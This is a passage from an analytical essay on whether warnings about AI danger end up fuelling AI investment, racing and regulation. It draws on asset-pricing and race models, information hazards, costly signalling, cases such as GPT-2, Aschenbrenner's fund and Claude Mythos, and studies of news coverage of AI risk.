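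In Chen's main set of numbers, the leap makes the economy 50% bigger but halves the household's share of it, leaving the household 25% poorer. Given the risk aversion Chen assumes, an extra dollar is then worth about three times as much to the household. Dividends from AI shares grow to 3.2 times their old level, and those from other shares to 1.2 times. Even if the chance of such a leap is only 1% per period, AI shares cost roughly twice as much as other shares per dollar of dividends.

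Extinction risk narrows this gap. In the model, extinction can only follow from the leap, so a higher chance of extinction removes futures in which AI shares would have paid off, as in the last row of the table. Warning that AI will take people's jobs therefore makes AI shares more attractive than warning that it will cause extinction, at least for investors who can't buy into the private companies.

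AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper, and Chen warns in the preface that its third proposition is wrong as stated. The results above do not depend on that proposition, but they require ordinary investors to think of Nvidia shares as insurance against unemployment. That motive is hard to distinguish from expecting Nvidia to make money.

### Interest rates

Investors who expect extinction cannot protect themselves by switching shares, but they can sell everything and spend the money first. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that a warning should therefore raise real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation. People who expect to die soon see no point in saving, and people who expect AI to make them rich save less or borrow against their future wealth. In both cases, borrowers must offer higher interest to attract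 the remaining savings.

The simplest version of the argument is the Ramsey rule,

r = ρ + g/σ

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to move consumption from one year to another. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%. Growth of 30%, which Chow and colleagues use as their benchmark for transformative AI, gives 31%. Extinction risk works through ρ, so a 5% yearly chance of it would add about 5 percentage points without any growth at all.

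There is evidence that life expectancy affects both saving and education. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. People in both cases faced only their own deaths, so they could still save for their children. People who truly expected extinction would lose that motive too, so the effect on their saving should be larger.

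The evidence on growth comes from comparing growth forecasts with real interest rates in many countries. An extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real interest rate about half a point higher, though changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates. If that relationship held, expected growth of 30% would still mean a real interest rate of around 17%.

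Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in January 2023, when real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that transformative AI was probably decades away or that markets were badly wrong. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

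The prediction that expected growth raises interest rates may be wrong. It assumes that people value extra money less as they become richer. Growth need not raise rates if people care mostly about being richer than their neighbours, or if AI keeps producing new things worth buying. Uncertainty about growth can even lower rates, because people save in case things go badly. These exceptions don't apply to savers who expect extinction, so the prediction that expected extinction raises rates is more reliable.

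Caleb Maresca's objection is about who gets the money. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in Maresca's model rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that the gains go to owners of risky assets, while buyers of safe bonds may expect to become poorer. Andrews and Farboodi also found that yields fell around new model releases, which fits Maresca's account better than the simple rule but fits several other accounts too.

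If Chow and colleagues are right, a widely believed warning would raise interest rates for all borrowers, including companies that borrow to build data centres. Its effect on share prices in general is unclear. Higher interest rates reduce today's value of distant profits, and if σ is below 1, rates rise by more than profits grow, so the average share price falls. The profits may also go to an unlisted company or to a government that seizes the technology. Theory therefore gives some support to the idea that warnings raise AI shares relative to other shares, but very little to the idea that they raise the whole stock market.

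We also can't use interest rates to tell which part of a warning people believed, because expecting AI to bring wealth and expecting it to cause extinction move rates in the same direction.

### Racing labs

Rival developers hear warnings too, and they can respond by building faster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

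Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity", and it runs from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (losing is as bad as a disaster). When no team knows how able anyone is, including itself, every team settles on

s = µ/(e × n), or 1 if that fraction is above 1.

A small cut in safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning, which is worth more when e is high. It also makes the team's AI slightly more likely to cause a disaster if the team wins. The formula gives the point at which these two effects balance. More rivals and more enmity make the race more dangerous, while a large µ makes it safer, because skill then counts for more than recklessness.

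Warnings affect the model's outcome through e, which is how much better winning is than losing, divided by how much better winning is than a disaster. Suppose there are four labs, µ is 1, and each lab values winning at 100, a rival's win at 50 and a disaster at 0. Then e is 0.5, every lab takes half the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Now suppose a famous scientist gives a speech about superintelligence.

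If the speech persuades the labs that winning is worth 200, e rises to 0.75 and the chance of disaster rises to 67%. If it instead persuades them that a disaster would be worth −100, e falls to 0.25 and every lab takes full precautions. If it does both, e stays at 0.5 and the chance of disaster doesn't change. In this model, the speech's capability claim and danger claim can cancel out exactly, and whether the speech helps depends on which claim the labs find more convincing.

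It also depends on how the labs feel about losing. If they come to regard a rival's victory as being as bad as the disaster itself, then e is 1 and the chance of disaster is 75%, however terrible the disaster is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which the fear of coming second removes the value of waiting and players race regardless of the catastrophe's size. "This technology could end the world, so our enemies must not get it first" is therefore about the worst warning one could give a developer.

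A warning can also reveal how far ahead a lab is. With the original numbers, the chance of disaster is 50% if the labs know nothing about anyone's ability, 68% if each knows only its own, and 61% if they all know everyone's. When abilities are public, the leader has to cut corners to stay ahead unless its lead is large. A warning that attracts a fifth lab also raises the chance of disaster, from the original 50% to 60%.

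Newer models give more support to the idea that danger deters. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), written after Dario Amodei called for slower AI development that September, two firms choose their speed at every moment, anywhere from a pause to a full race. Safety research advances at its own steady rate, and whenever the leading AI gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model of this kind by Fudenberg and Koh, in which the race can go on forever if the risk is low but not if it is high. In that model, a warning that convinces both firms the risk is high could stop the race, while a reassuring message could keep it going.

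That model also differs from the 2013 one on secrecy. Hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to maintain, presumably because neither firm can see whether the other is cheating. In the 2013 model, where teams can't cooperate, not knowing each other's capabilities helps them.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries and separates the winner's advantage from the cost of losing control. The authors assume that a country that races and wins has a 0.85 probability of avoiding catastrophe, and they allow the cost of losing control to exceed the benefit of winning. Under these assumptions, a country can prefer a moratorium purely out of self-interest. Warnings about loss of control should make that preference more likely, while boasts about the winner's power should make it less likely.

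These models all assume that developers act rationally and agree on what they are racing for. The models help show which beliefs matter, but their percentages are not forecasts. They also mostly leave out people who could change the rules. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements as a way out of the race they model, and a government that heard the same warning could require the precautions that no lab would take alone.

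### Attention as a hazard

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) describes a simpler way for warnings to backfire. Bostrom calls it an attention hazard: drawing attention to "some particularly potent or relevant ideas or data" increases risk, even if the ideas are already public. An attacker has a huge number of possible methods to search through, and defenders who keep talking about viruses rather than explosives tell the attacker where to look. The better defenders are at identifying their worst weakness, the more their discussion helps the attacker.

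Bostrom's examples are mostly military, but the reasoning also applies to companies and governments deciding where to invest. A minister who has never thought about AI may hear that it could overpower humanity and conclude that the country needs its own. Bostrom also notes that merely showing that something is possible, as the first nuclear bomb did, encourages others to try it.

Unlike criti-hype, an information hazard in Bostrom's sense involves true information. Removing every exaggeration from a warning would therefore not remove the hazard, and might make it worse, because people are more likely to believe a sober warning.

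Keeping quiet doesn't reliably solve the problem either, because clumsy attempts to suppress an idea suggest that it is valuable, and banning a book attracts more readers to it. Bostrom considers the possibility that studying existential risk does more harm than good, but says only that "one likes to believe" the opposite. He doesn't estimate the size of any of these effects.

The hazard has probably shrunk for AI in general. In 2011 a warning about superintelligence could introduce the idea to a rich reader who had never taken it seriously. By 2026 most investors and ministers already knew that AI was powerful, so another general warning could add little. But an attacker can still learn something new from a detailed warning about a particular way to misuse a model.

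### Cheap talk and costly signals

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political science paper on topics such as the causes of war, starts from the problem that people can't credibly reveal what they know when others see that they have a reason to misrepresent it. AI labs are in that position, even if their leaders are sincere.

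A costly signal works only if the act costs a promoter more than it costs a sincere person. It separates the two when

net cost to a sincere lab < gain from being believed < net cost to a promotional lab.

Suppose that being believed is worth 50 to any lab, and that delaying a new model for three months loses 80 in sales. A promotional lab won't delay. A sincere lab values the reduced danger at 40, so its net cost is only 40, less than the 50 it gains, and it delays. If the delay lost only 30 in sales, both labs would do it, and it wouldn't show which one was sincere. If it lost 150, neither would. Anthropic's share sale increases what the company gains from being believed, so it has to give up more to convince a sceptic.

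Delaying a release is a fairly good signal that a company's warning is sincere if a rival can use the time. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product, giving up the chance to be first. But a company with an unfinished product or too few computers would also have waited. The delay of Mythos is harder to interpret because when Anthropic explained it, the company also told every potential customer how good the model was at finding security flaws. If this created demand, a company that only wanted to promote the model might have lost nothing by waiting.

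Withdrawing a model that already earns money is more convincing, because the product works and outsiders can estimate the lost revenue. The withdrawal must be voluntary, though, since a recall under government orders reveals nothing about the lab's motives. It must also last long enough to hurt the lab financially. If customers simply move to the lab's next model, the lab has only replaced one product with another.

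Outside testing may not distinguish sincere labs from promotional ones. A promotional lab might welcome testers who report that its model is frighteningly capable, because the report would be good publicity from an independent source. Testing separates the two only if the testers can do something a promoter would fear, such as publishing evidence that the lab exaggerated or stopping a release until the lab fixes a problem. A sincere lab has less to lose from either, because it wants to know whether it is wrong and would rather not release a dangerous model.

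Support for binding laws works in a similar way, although a large company may like rules that its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. OpenAI's opposition to California's Senate Bill 1047 was at least evidence that it expected the bill to cost it something.

*Decoding Intentions*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that governments include costly signals in their crisis planning. It also cautions that such signals can confuse some audiences, and that openness may conflict with privacy and security. Confusion is a particular problem for warnings about AI, because different audiences draw different conclusions from the same act. A lab that gives up money over a dangerous model shows a government that its fear is genuine, but it also shows investors that it believes its claims about the model's power, and gives rivals a reason to build a similar one.

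## Cases in which warnings were followed by money, products or regulation

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all exist partly because their founders were afraid of AI. They are the clearest example of warnings about AI leading people to build it, though most of the money came later, from investors with other motives.

### The founding of the labs

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. The next year, Legg told an interviewer that AI was the greatest risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, invested early in DeepMind after Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays made him worried about AI. Elon Musk also invested early, and later said he had wanted to keep an eye on the technology rather than make money.

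Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which gave some of these people a new worry. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman and Musk announced OpenAI that December with $1 billion in pledges. Musk had pushed for a large figure because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

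Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, partly over disagreements about safety. Jaan Tallinn led its first funding round, of $124 million. Sam Bankman-Fried led the next, of $580 million, a few months before his company FTX collapsed. Bankman-Fried belonged to the effective altruism movement, whose members had worried about AI for years. He also funded AI governance research.

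The most direct testimony is a February 2023 Twitter post in which Altman credited Yudkowsky with doing more than anyone else to speed up human-level AI. Yudkowsky has spent two decades warning that such an AI would probably kill everyone. Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took its goal seriously, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been partly teasing a critic, but his post is consistent with the emails and the names of the early investors.

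The larger sums came from companies with a different fear, that of falling behind their rivals. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, emailed Satya Nadella and Bill Gates about OpenAI. Confino (2024) reports that rivals' progress in AI had made Scott "very, very worried" and that he thought Microsoft was falling drastically behind. A court later released the exchange, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), which discusses how the scale of ambition at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain was shaping the design of data centres and chips. Nadella replied that the email explained why he wanted to go ahead. The next month Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, about seven times as much as all the donors had given. Anthropic's funding followed a similar path, and Amazon and Google invested billions in the company from 2023.

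Fear of AI motivated OpenAI's founders and its early funding, while competition motivated most of the later funding. The early money mattered more than its size suggests, because without it there would have been no OpenAI for Microsoft to invest in.

Large companies would have built powerful AI anyway. Google had an AI research group, Google Brain, from 2011. After neural networks won an image recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, technology companies competed to hire the few people who understood them. Google researchers also published the design on which today's language models are based. But Google was slow to turn it into a public chatbot until OpenAI's ChatGPT forced it to hurry. The fears of OpenAI's founders therefore probably made today's AI arrive sooner, perhaps by a few years. They may also have led to more safety research than Google would have done alone, and nobody knows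 which effect was larger.

These founders were rich or technically skilled people who had absorbed long arguments that AI would be enormously powerful and that somebody careless might build it first. Together, those beliefs give someone who can start a company a strong reason to do so, but they give a newspaper reader much less reason to act. The history of the labs therefore supports the claim that warnings promote AI among rival developers, but it provides little evidence about customers.

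### GPT-2 in 2019

Four months before Scott's email, OpenAI became the best-known example of a lab holding back its own work. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), but released only a version less than a tenth that size. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others, or produce spam and phishing messages in bulk. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model. The announcement ended by inviting people excited about language models to apply for jobs there.

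OpenAI was fairly modest about what GPT-2 could do, acknowledging that it usually took a few tries to get a good sample and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. The press was less restrained, and TechTalks' *Why OpenAI’s fake news warnings are a bit overblown* (2019) quotes a headline that described the text generator as so good that "it's considered too dangerous to release".

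OpenAI was partly responsible for this. The researcher Matt Gardner complained, in a post that The Next Web reproduced, that journalists had seen the large model's results early, under an embargo, while no researcher he knew of had. "Yes, they intentionally blew it up," he wrote. The digital rights group EFF criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. According to CSET, many machine learning researchers thought OpenAI was deliberately creating hype, while people working on AI policy were mostly pleased that a lab had begun to think about what it should publish.

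There was a reasonable defence for pairing the warning with a demonstration. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) reports that its author had warned about the misuse of language models for some time, and had helped develop some of the methods behind them. The wider research community took notice only after OpenAI demonstrated what was possible, but such a demonstration also advertises the technology.

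OpenAI released the larger versions of GPT-2 in stages: a 355-million-parameter model in May, a 774-million-parameter model in August and the full version in November. During that time, researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that further training could make the model write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists and other extremists.

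Misuse outside the laboratory was much harder to find. When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* how OpenAI monitored forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but no sign that anyone had begun, and the people talking seemed to know little about machine learning. They concluded that unskilled attackers were a less immediate threat than OpenAI had thought, but cautioned that they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

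Solaiman and colleagues believed that media attention after the February announcement had caused the talk of misuse, which had declined by the middle of May. This is a small instance of Bostrom's attention hazard, in which a warning draws attackers' attention to a method. It apparently did no harm because the attackers lacked the skill to act on the idea, but they might not have needed any skill with a model that anyone could use by typing a request.

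Withholding GPT-2 did little to stop others from replicating it. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so, and Nvidia had trained a model of the same type that was five times larger. Two students at Brown University published their own version. One of them, Vanya Cohen, said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the original mostly slowed research on detecting fake text. Conor Leahy, an independent researcher, also replicated the model and planned to release it in defiance of OpenAI, but decided not to after talking to OpenAI and others.

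It also made OpenAI famous. MIT Technology Review wrote that the lab had "catapulted itself into the public eye". It is less clear whether this fame led Microsoft to invest a billion dollars five months later. Scott was worried about what rivals could build, and GPT-2 would have impressed Microsoft's engineers even if OpenAI had released all of it on the first day. The fame probably did help OpenAI recruit.

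### Aschenbrenner's essay and fund

The connection between a warning and money is easiest to trace in the case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who both warned about AI and raised money to invest in it. He worked on the OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems far smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, saying he had leaked information. He says the real reason was a memo he had written about the company's poor security. OpenAI denies that the memo led to his firing.

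Two months later, Aschenbrenner (2024) argued in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay series, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was "strikingly plausible" by 2027. He wrote that hundreds of millions of copies of AGI could then automate AI research and compress ten years of progress into one. He expected companies to spend trillions of dollars on chips, data centres and power stations before 2030.

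In the essays, Aschenbrenner also warned that nobody knew how to control systems much smarter than people, and that failure "could easily be catastrophic". He said the labs' security was so weak that they were handing their secrets to the Chinese Communist Party. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes a prediction that crucial breakthroughs would leak within 12 to 24 months. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to stay ahead of China and predicted that the government would be running its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

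At about the same time, he started a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness. His blog post announcing the essays began by claiming, in the language of investors, that "virtually nobody is pricing in what's coming in AI". *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he told a podcast, "If AGI were priced in tomorrow, you could maybe make 100x." The fund's early backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross.

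By October 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion. Its later history was wilder:

- It reportedly gained 439% in the first half of 2026, much of it with borrowed money, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*.
- In July AI shares fell, the banks demanded more collateral, and the fund had to sell nearly all its publicly traded shares to Citadel, a much larger hedge fund. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* puts its assets at $45 billion at their peak and about $10 billion after the crisis.
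- It lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September, as Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reports from a letter to investors.

The fund's latest reported size is more than $10 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (19 November 2026). The article gives the fund's size before the crisis only as more than $20 billion, so the peak is uncertain. It also estimates the fund's stake in Anthropic at $5 billion.

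The essays almost certainly helped raise this money. Aschenbrenner was in his early twenties and had never managed a fund, and investors told Goldman that the essays and the fund's early bets had impressed them. But the investment case depended on the essays' claim about AI's capabilities, not on their warning of catastrophe. The fund bought shares in companies that made chips or supplied electricity, and those shares would rise if AI spread quickly, whether or not anyone solved the problem of controlling it.

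Some AI safety researchers felt betrayed for this reason. They told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had taken arguments for caution and regulation and turned them into a sales pitch. His friend Sholto Douglas, of Anthropic, saw the fund as a way for Aschenbrenner to gain credibility in finance by betting on his own forecast. According to a spokesperson, nearly all of Aschenbrenner's net worth was in the fund. Risking that much of his own money is evidence that he believed in rapid progress, but not of how much he feared the result.

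When Aschenbrenner's fund buys Intel shares on the stock market, the money goes to whoever sold them, not to Intel. The purchase affects construction only indirectly, by raising the share price, and even $45 billion was small compared with what the largest technology companies were already spending. Buying new shares in a private company such as Anthropic finances development directly, but the $5 billion figure for that stake is its current value, not what the fund paid. Aschenbrenner's ideas were also common in the labs before he wrote them down. Most of the AI boom would therefore have happened without him, though he may have influenced other investors. When a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek caused AI shares to fall in January 2025, a large technology fund reportedly kept its shares after an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine." The person who told Goldman this story had invested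 in Aschenbrenner's fund and advised it.

The essays' effect on government may be more important. Goldman writes that policymakers and national security officials passed them around. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was at OpenAI at the same time as Aschenbrenner, worried that people who wanted to speed up AI at all costs would use the essays, even if Aschenbrenner did not agree. A former strategist in the effective altruism movement thought that talk of a race to AGI could become self-fulfilling. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the most harmful warnings are those that make losing to a rival look unbearable. But the US government was already restricting chip exports to China in 2022, so Aschenbrenner added to a rivalry that was well under way.

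### Claude Mythos in 2026

OpenAI's 2019 announcement of GPT-2 lists Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark among its writers. All three later co-founded Anthropic. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release and offered it only to selected technology and security organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

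*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* says that Anthropic published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling. Particle's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Mythos Preview With Partner-Only Access Under Project Glasswing* reports that the company promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million for groups that secure open-source software.

InfoQ (2026) describes a Reddit discussion about whether Mythos was more marketing, with GPT-2 cited as an earlier example. Sam Altman, whose own company had faced a similar accusation in 2019, accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing on Ashlee Vance's podcast (Neowin, *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*). Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes him comparing Anthropic to someone who announces a bomb and then says,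 "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". Altman suggested that some people used safety to justify keeping AI in a few hands, and said that OpenAI would lean towards broader releases.

The joke was a little unfair, because Anthropic had offered to give away the $100 million in free use of Mythos. Free use can still be good marketing, since a company that repairs its software with Mythos may become a paying customer. But OpenAI itself later restricted access to a security tool of its own, either as fear-based marketing or because it had found that restricting a tool for breaking into computers is sensible. We can therefore infer little from the restriction about which lab was sincere.

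The claims about Mythos were easier to check than those about GPT-2, because other people can confirm that a security flaw exists, whereas whether a fake article will mislead voters is a matter of judgement. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Two were in open-source programs, whose code anyone can read. Human inspection had missed the one in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years and the one in the video software FFmpeg for 16. Willison (2026), a software developer outside the company, accepted the case for the restriction in his post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. A commenter quoted by InfoQ agreed that the model might be useful for finding flaws but said nobody knew whether it was good or affordable for anything else.

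Because the central claim was true, Mythos fits the definition of hype badly. It can still have been effective marketing.

Anthropic released the next version nine weeks later. According to mythos.one's *Claude Mythos Release Date and What We Know So Far*, the public got Claude Fable 5, which had extra safeguards, on 9 June 2026, while Claude Mythos 5 remained restricted. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, which no marketing plan would have included. An executive order that month also called for a voluntary arrangement under which the government would see the strongest models up to 30 days before release. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6. An October 2026 article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De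 Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes these steps as licensing in practice, although the order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement.

Anthropic's warning probably contributed to the executive order. Neowin reports that governments around the world raised alarms after Anthropic's claims about Mythos. The administration had previously shown little patience for such fears, and David Sacks had declared the doomers wrong. The most likely reason it changed its mind is that a model could now break into every major operating system. The order also resembles Project Glasswing in letting trusted people see a model before everyone else.

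It is harder to say whether the warning had an effect separate from that of the model itself. If Anthropic had quietly released Mythos in April, officials would have heard about it soon, perhaps from the victims of an attack, and might have responded more harshly. The forced withdrawal came three days after a public release and two months after the warning, so the release is the likelier trigger. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, so outsiders cannot check what persuaded it. My best guess is that the warning led the government to respond earlier and in a more orderly way than it otherwise would have, but the evidence is mostly the order of events.

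The withdrawal also counts against the idea that warnings keep regulators away. Anthropic may have hoped to win political favour by sounding responsible, but it became the first company to lose its best products for almost three weeks.

### The missing comparisons

All four of these cases are famous because money, products or regulation followed. Goldman says that many long essays about AI risk appear every year and that most are forgotten after a brief debate on a small forum. Nobody writes the history of the essays that didn't lead to a hedge fund. If one warning in a thousand attracts a billion dollars, a collection of well-known cases will make it look as though they all do.

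Companies also invest in AI, and gain from it, without warning about its dangers. Meta spent very large sums on AI while Mark Zuckerberg dismissed talk of an AI takeover, and Nvidia, whose chief executive puts the chance of doomsday at zero, became one of the most valuable companies in the world. Testing whether warnings attract investment would require comparing labs that warn with similar labs that don't, and there are too few frontier labs to do that.

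GPT-2 can be roughly compared with Grover, a similar model that could write convincing fake news. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington revealed Grover in May 2019 and, like OpenAI, withheld the largest version, but Grover never became nearly as famous. So withholding a model is not enough to make a lab widely known, though OpenAI had the advantages of going first and briefing journalists. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

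The hardest problem in measuring a warning's effect is that a lab usually warns about a model just as it reveals what the model can do. Investors who put money into Anthropic after April 2026 may have been attracted by its warning, by the flaws Mythos had found, or by sales of its other products. Separating these influences would require announcing the same model once with a warning and once without.

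## What media studies find about the coverage of AI danger

Most people who knew about the 2023 extinction statement or Mythos learned of them from the news, so journalists decided how much of each warning reached them. Researchers who analyze newspaper coverage of AI have found that it often discusses harm but does not often discuss extinction. Before ChatGPT, people from AI companies mostly appeared in articles about AI's benefits.

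### How much coverage is about danger

*An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 factsheet on British coverage from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, found that business people were the largest group of sources, followed by scientists. It called for a wider range of voices. Right-leaning outlets wrote more about investment and national security, and left-leaning ones more about discrimination and privacy. Other early studies also found favourable coverage. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues of 30 studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing".

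By 2021 the balance was closer, at least in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. For *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), graduate students coded 208 articles that these newspapers published between July 2021 and June 2022. Benefits were more prominent in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. The Journal was by far the most favourable and the Post the most critical.

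Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular free news sites, covering the six months before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They used software to label the kind of situation in each sentence about AI, such as a warning, and AI's role in it. Coverage rose tenfold, and AI became more closely associated with danger. Ryazanov and colleagues don't claim that ChatGPT caused the change in language. Their sample ended on 31 May 2023, so it also includes the reaction to that spring's open letters.

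In a larger study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos used OpenAI's GPT-4o to search 31,252 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They found that 12,385 of the articles, or about 40%, mentioned at least one negative effect of AI.

Business news about AI has stayed more positive than negative. The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) reports on 498 hand-coded articles about AI in Danish companies, of which 47% were positive and 32% neutral. But the share of Wall Street Journal articles about AI risk rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, according to a dataset built for research on markets.

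We can't combine these percentages into a trend because the researchers counted different things. If an article praised a medical AI and mentioned privacy in passing, Vicsek and colleagues would count it as mainly favourable, while Allaham and colleagues would count it as reporting harm. The safest conclusion is that danger became a more common subject after ChatGPT's release, and that plenty of AI news still has little to do with danger.

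### Extinction and present harms

Vicsek and colleagues studied 208 articles published in three American newspapers before ChatGPT's release. Only a few mentioned extinction, and only five mentioned mass unemployment. The most common complaint, in 53% of the articles, was that AI didn't work well enough.

The best estimate for the period around ChatGPT's release comes from an earlier and wider study by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025). They collected 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, again from January 2022 to October 2024. GPT-4o summarised the harms in each article and sorted them into categories, and an article could count in more than one.

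| Type of risk | Share of 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as relying on AI too much | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as sexual images made without consent | 8.3% |
| Existential, such as extinction and loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

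The 16,312 articles seem to be those that reported some harm. If so, existential risk came up in roughly 3% of all the AI news collected.

These figures are approximate. Two human coders agreed almost perfectly on a sample of 1,060 harms, but GPT-4o put about 15% of the same harms into a plainly wrong category. The researchers dropped half of their twelve categories because the model missed too many cases in them. They also couldn't open most of the articles they found, often because of paywalls, so the sample overrepresents free news sites. Still, even if the true figure for existential risk were twice as high, it would be far below the combined figure for lost jobs, deception, privacy and discrimination.

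Societal risks appeared in seven times as many news articles as existential ones, which is some evidence against the argument that talk of extinction diverts attention from present harms. The diversion could still be real, because a count gives a front-page story about extinction the same weight as a paragraph about privacy at the bottom of a business article. It also can't show what journalists would have written if nobody had mentioned extinction. And newspapers are only a rough guide to what legislators pay attention to.

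*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* found that right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of articles and left-wing outlets in 6.8%. This is a little surprising because many of the people who want to regulate AI companies are on the left, although so are most critics of extinction talk. In the later six-country study, American right-wing outlets writing about unsafe AI concentrated on systems that might be powerful enough to wipe out humanity, while left-wing outlets wrote about chatbots that worked badly, with guardrails that were easy to break.

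Coverage of AI danger gives readers little practical advice. In the six-country study, the category for over-reliance, unsafe use and loss of human control over decisions was the least covered of seven, at about 9%. *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal held society responsible for AI's ethical problems more often than they held individuals responsible. So a regular reader probably learns more about what governments and companies should do than about how to check a chatbot's answer. If this coverage encourages caution, I expect it to help institutions prepare more than it helps users stay vigilant.

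### Whom journalists quote

Between 2009 and 2018, five American newspapers cited business sources more often than researchers in their coverage of AI. In *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) studied 399 of their articles and found that 65% cited someone from a business and 29% cited a researcher.
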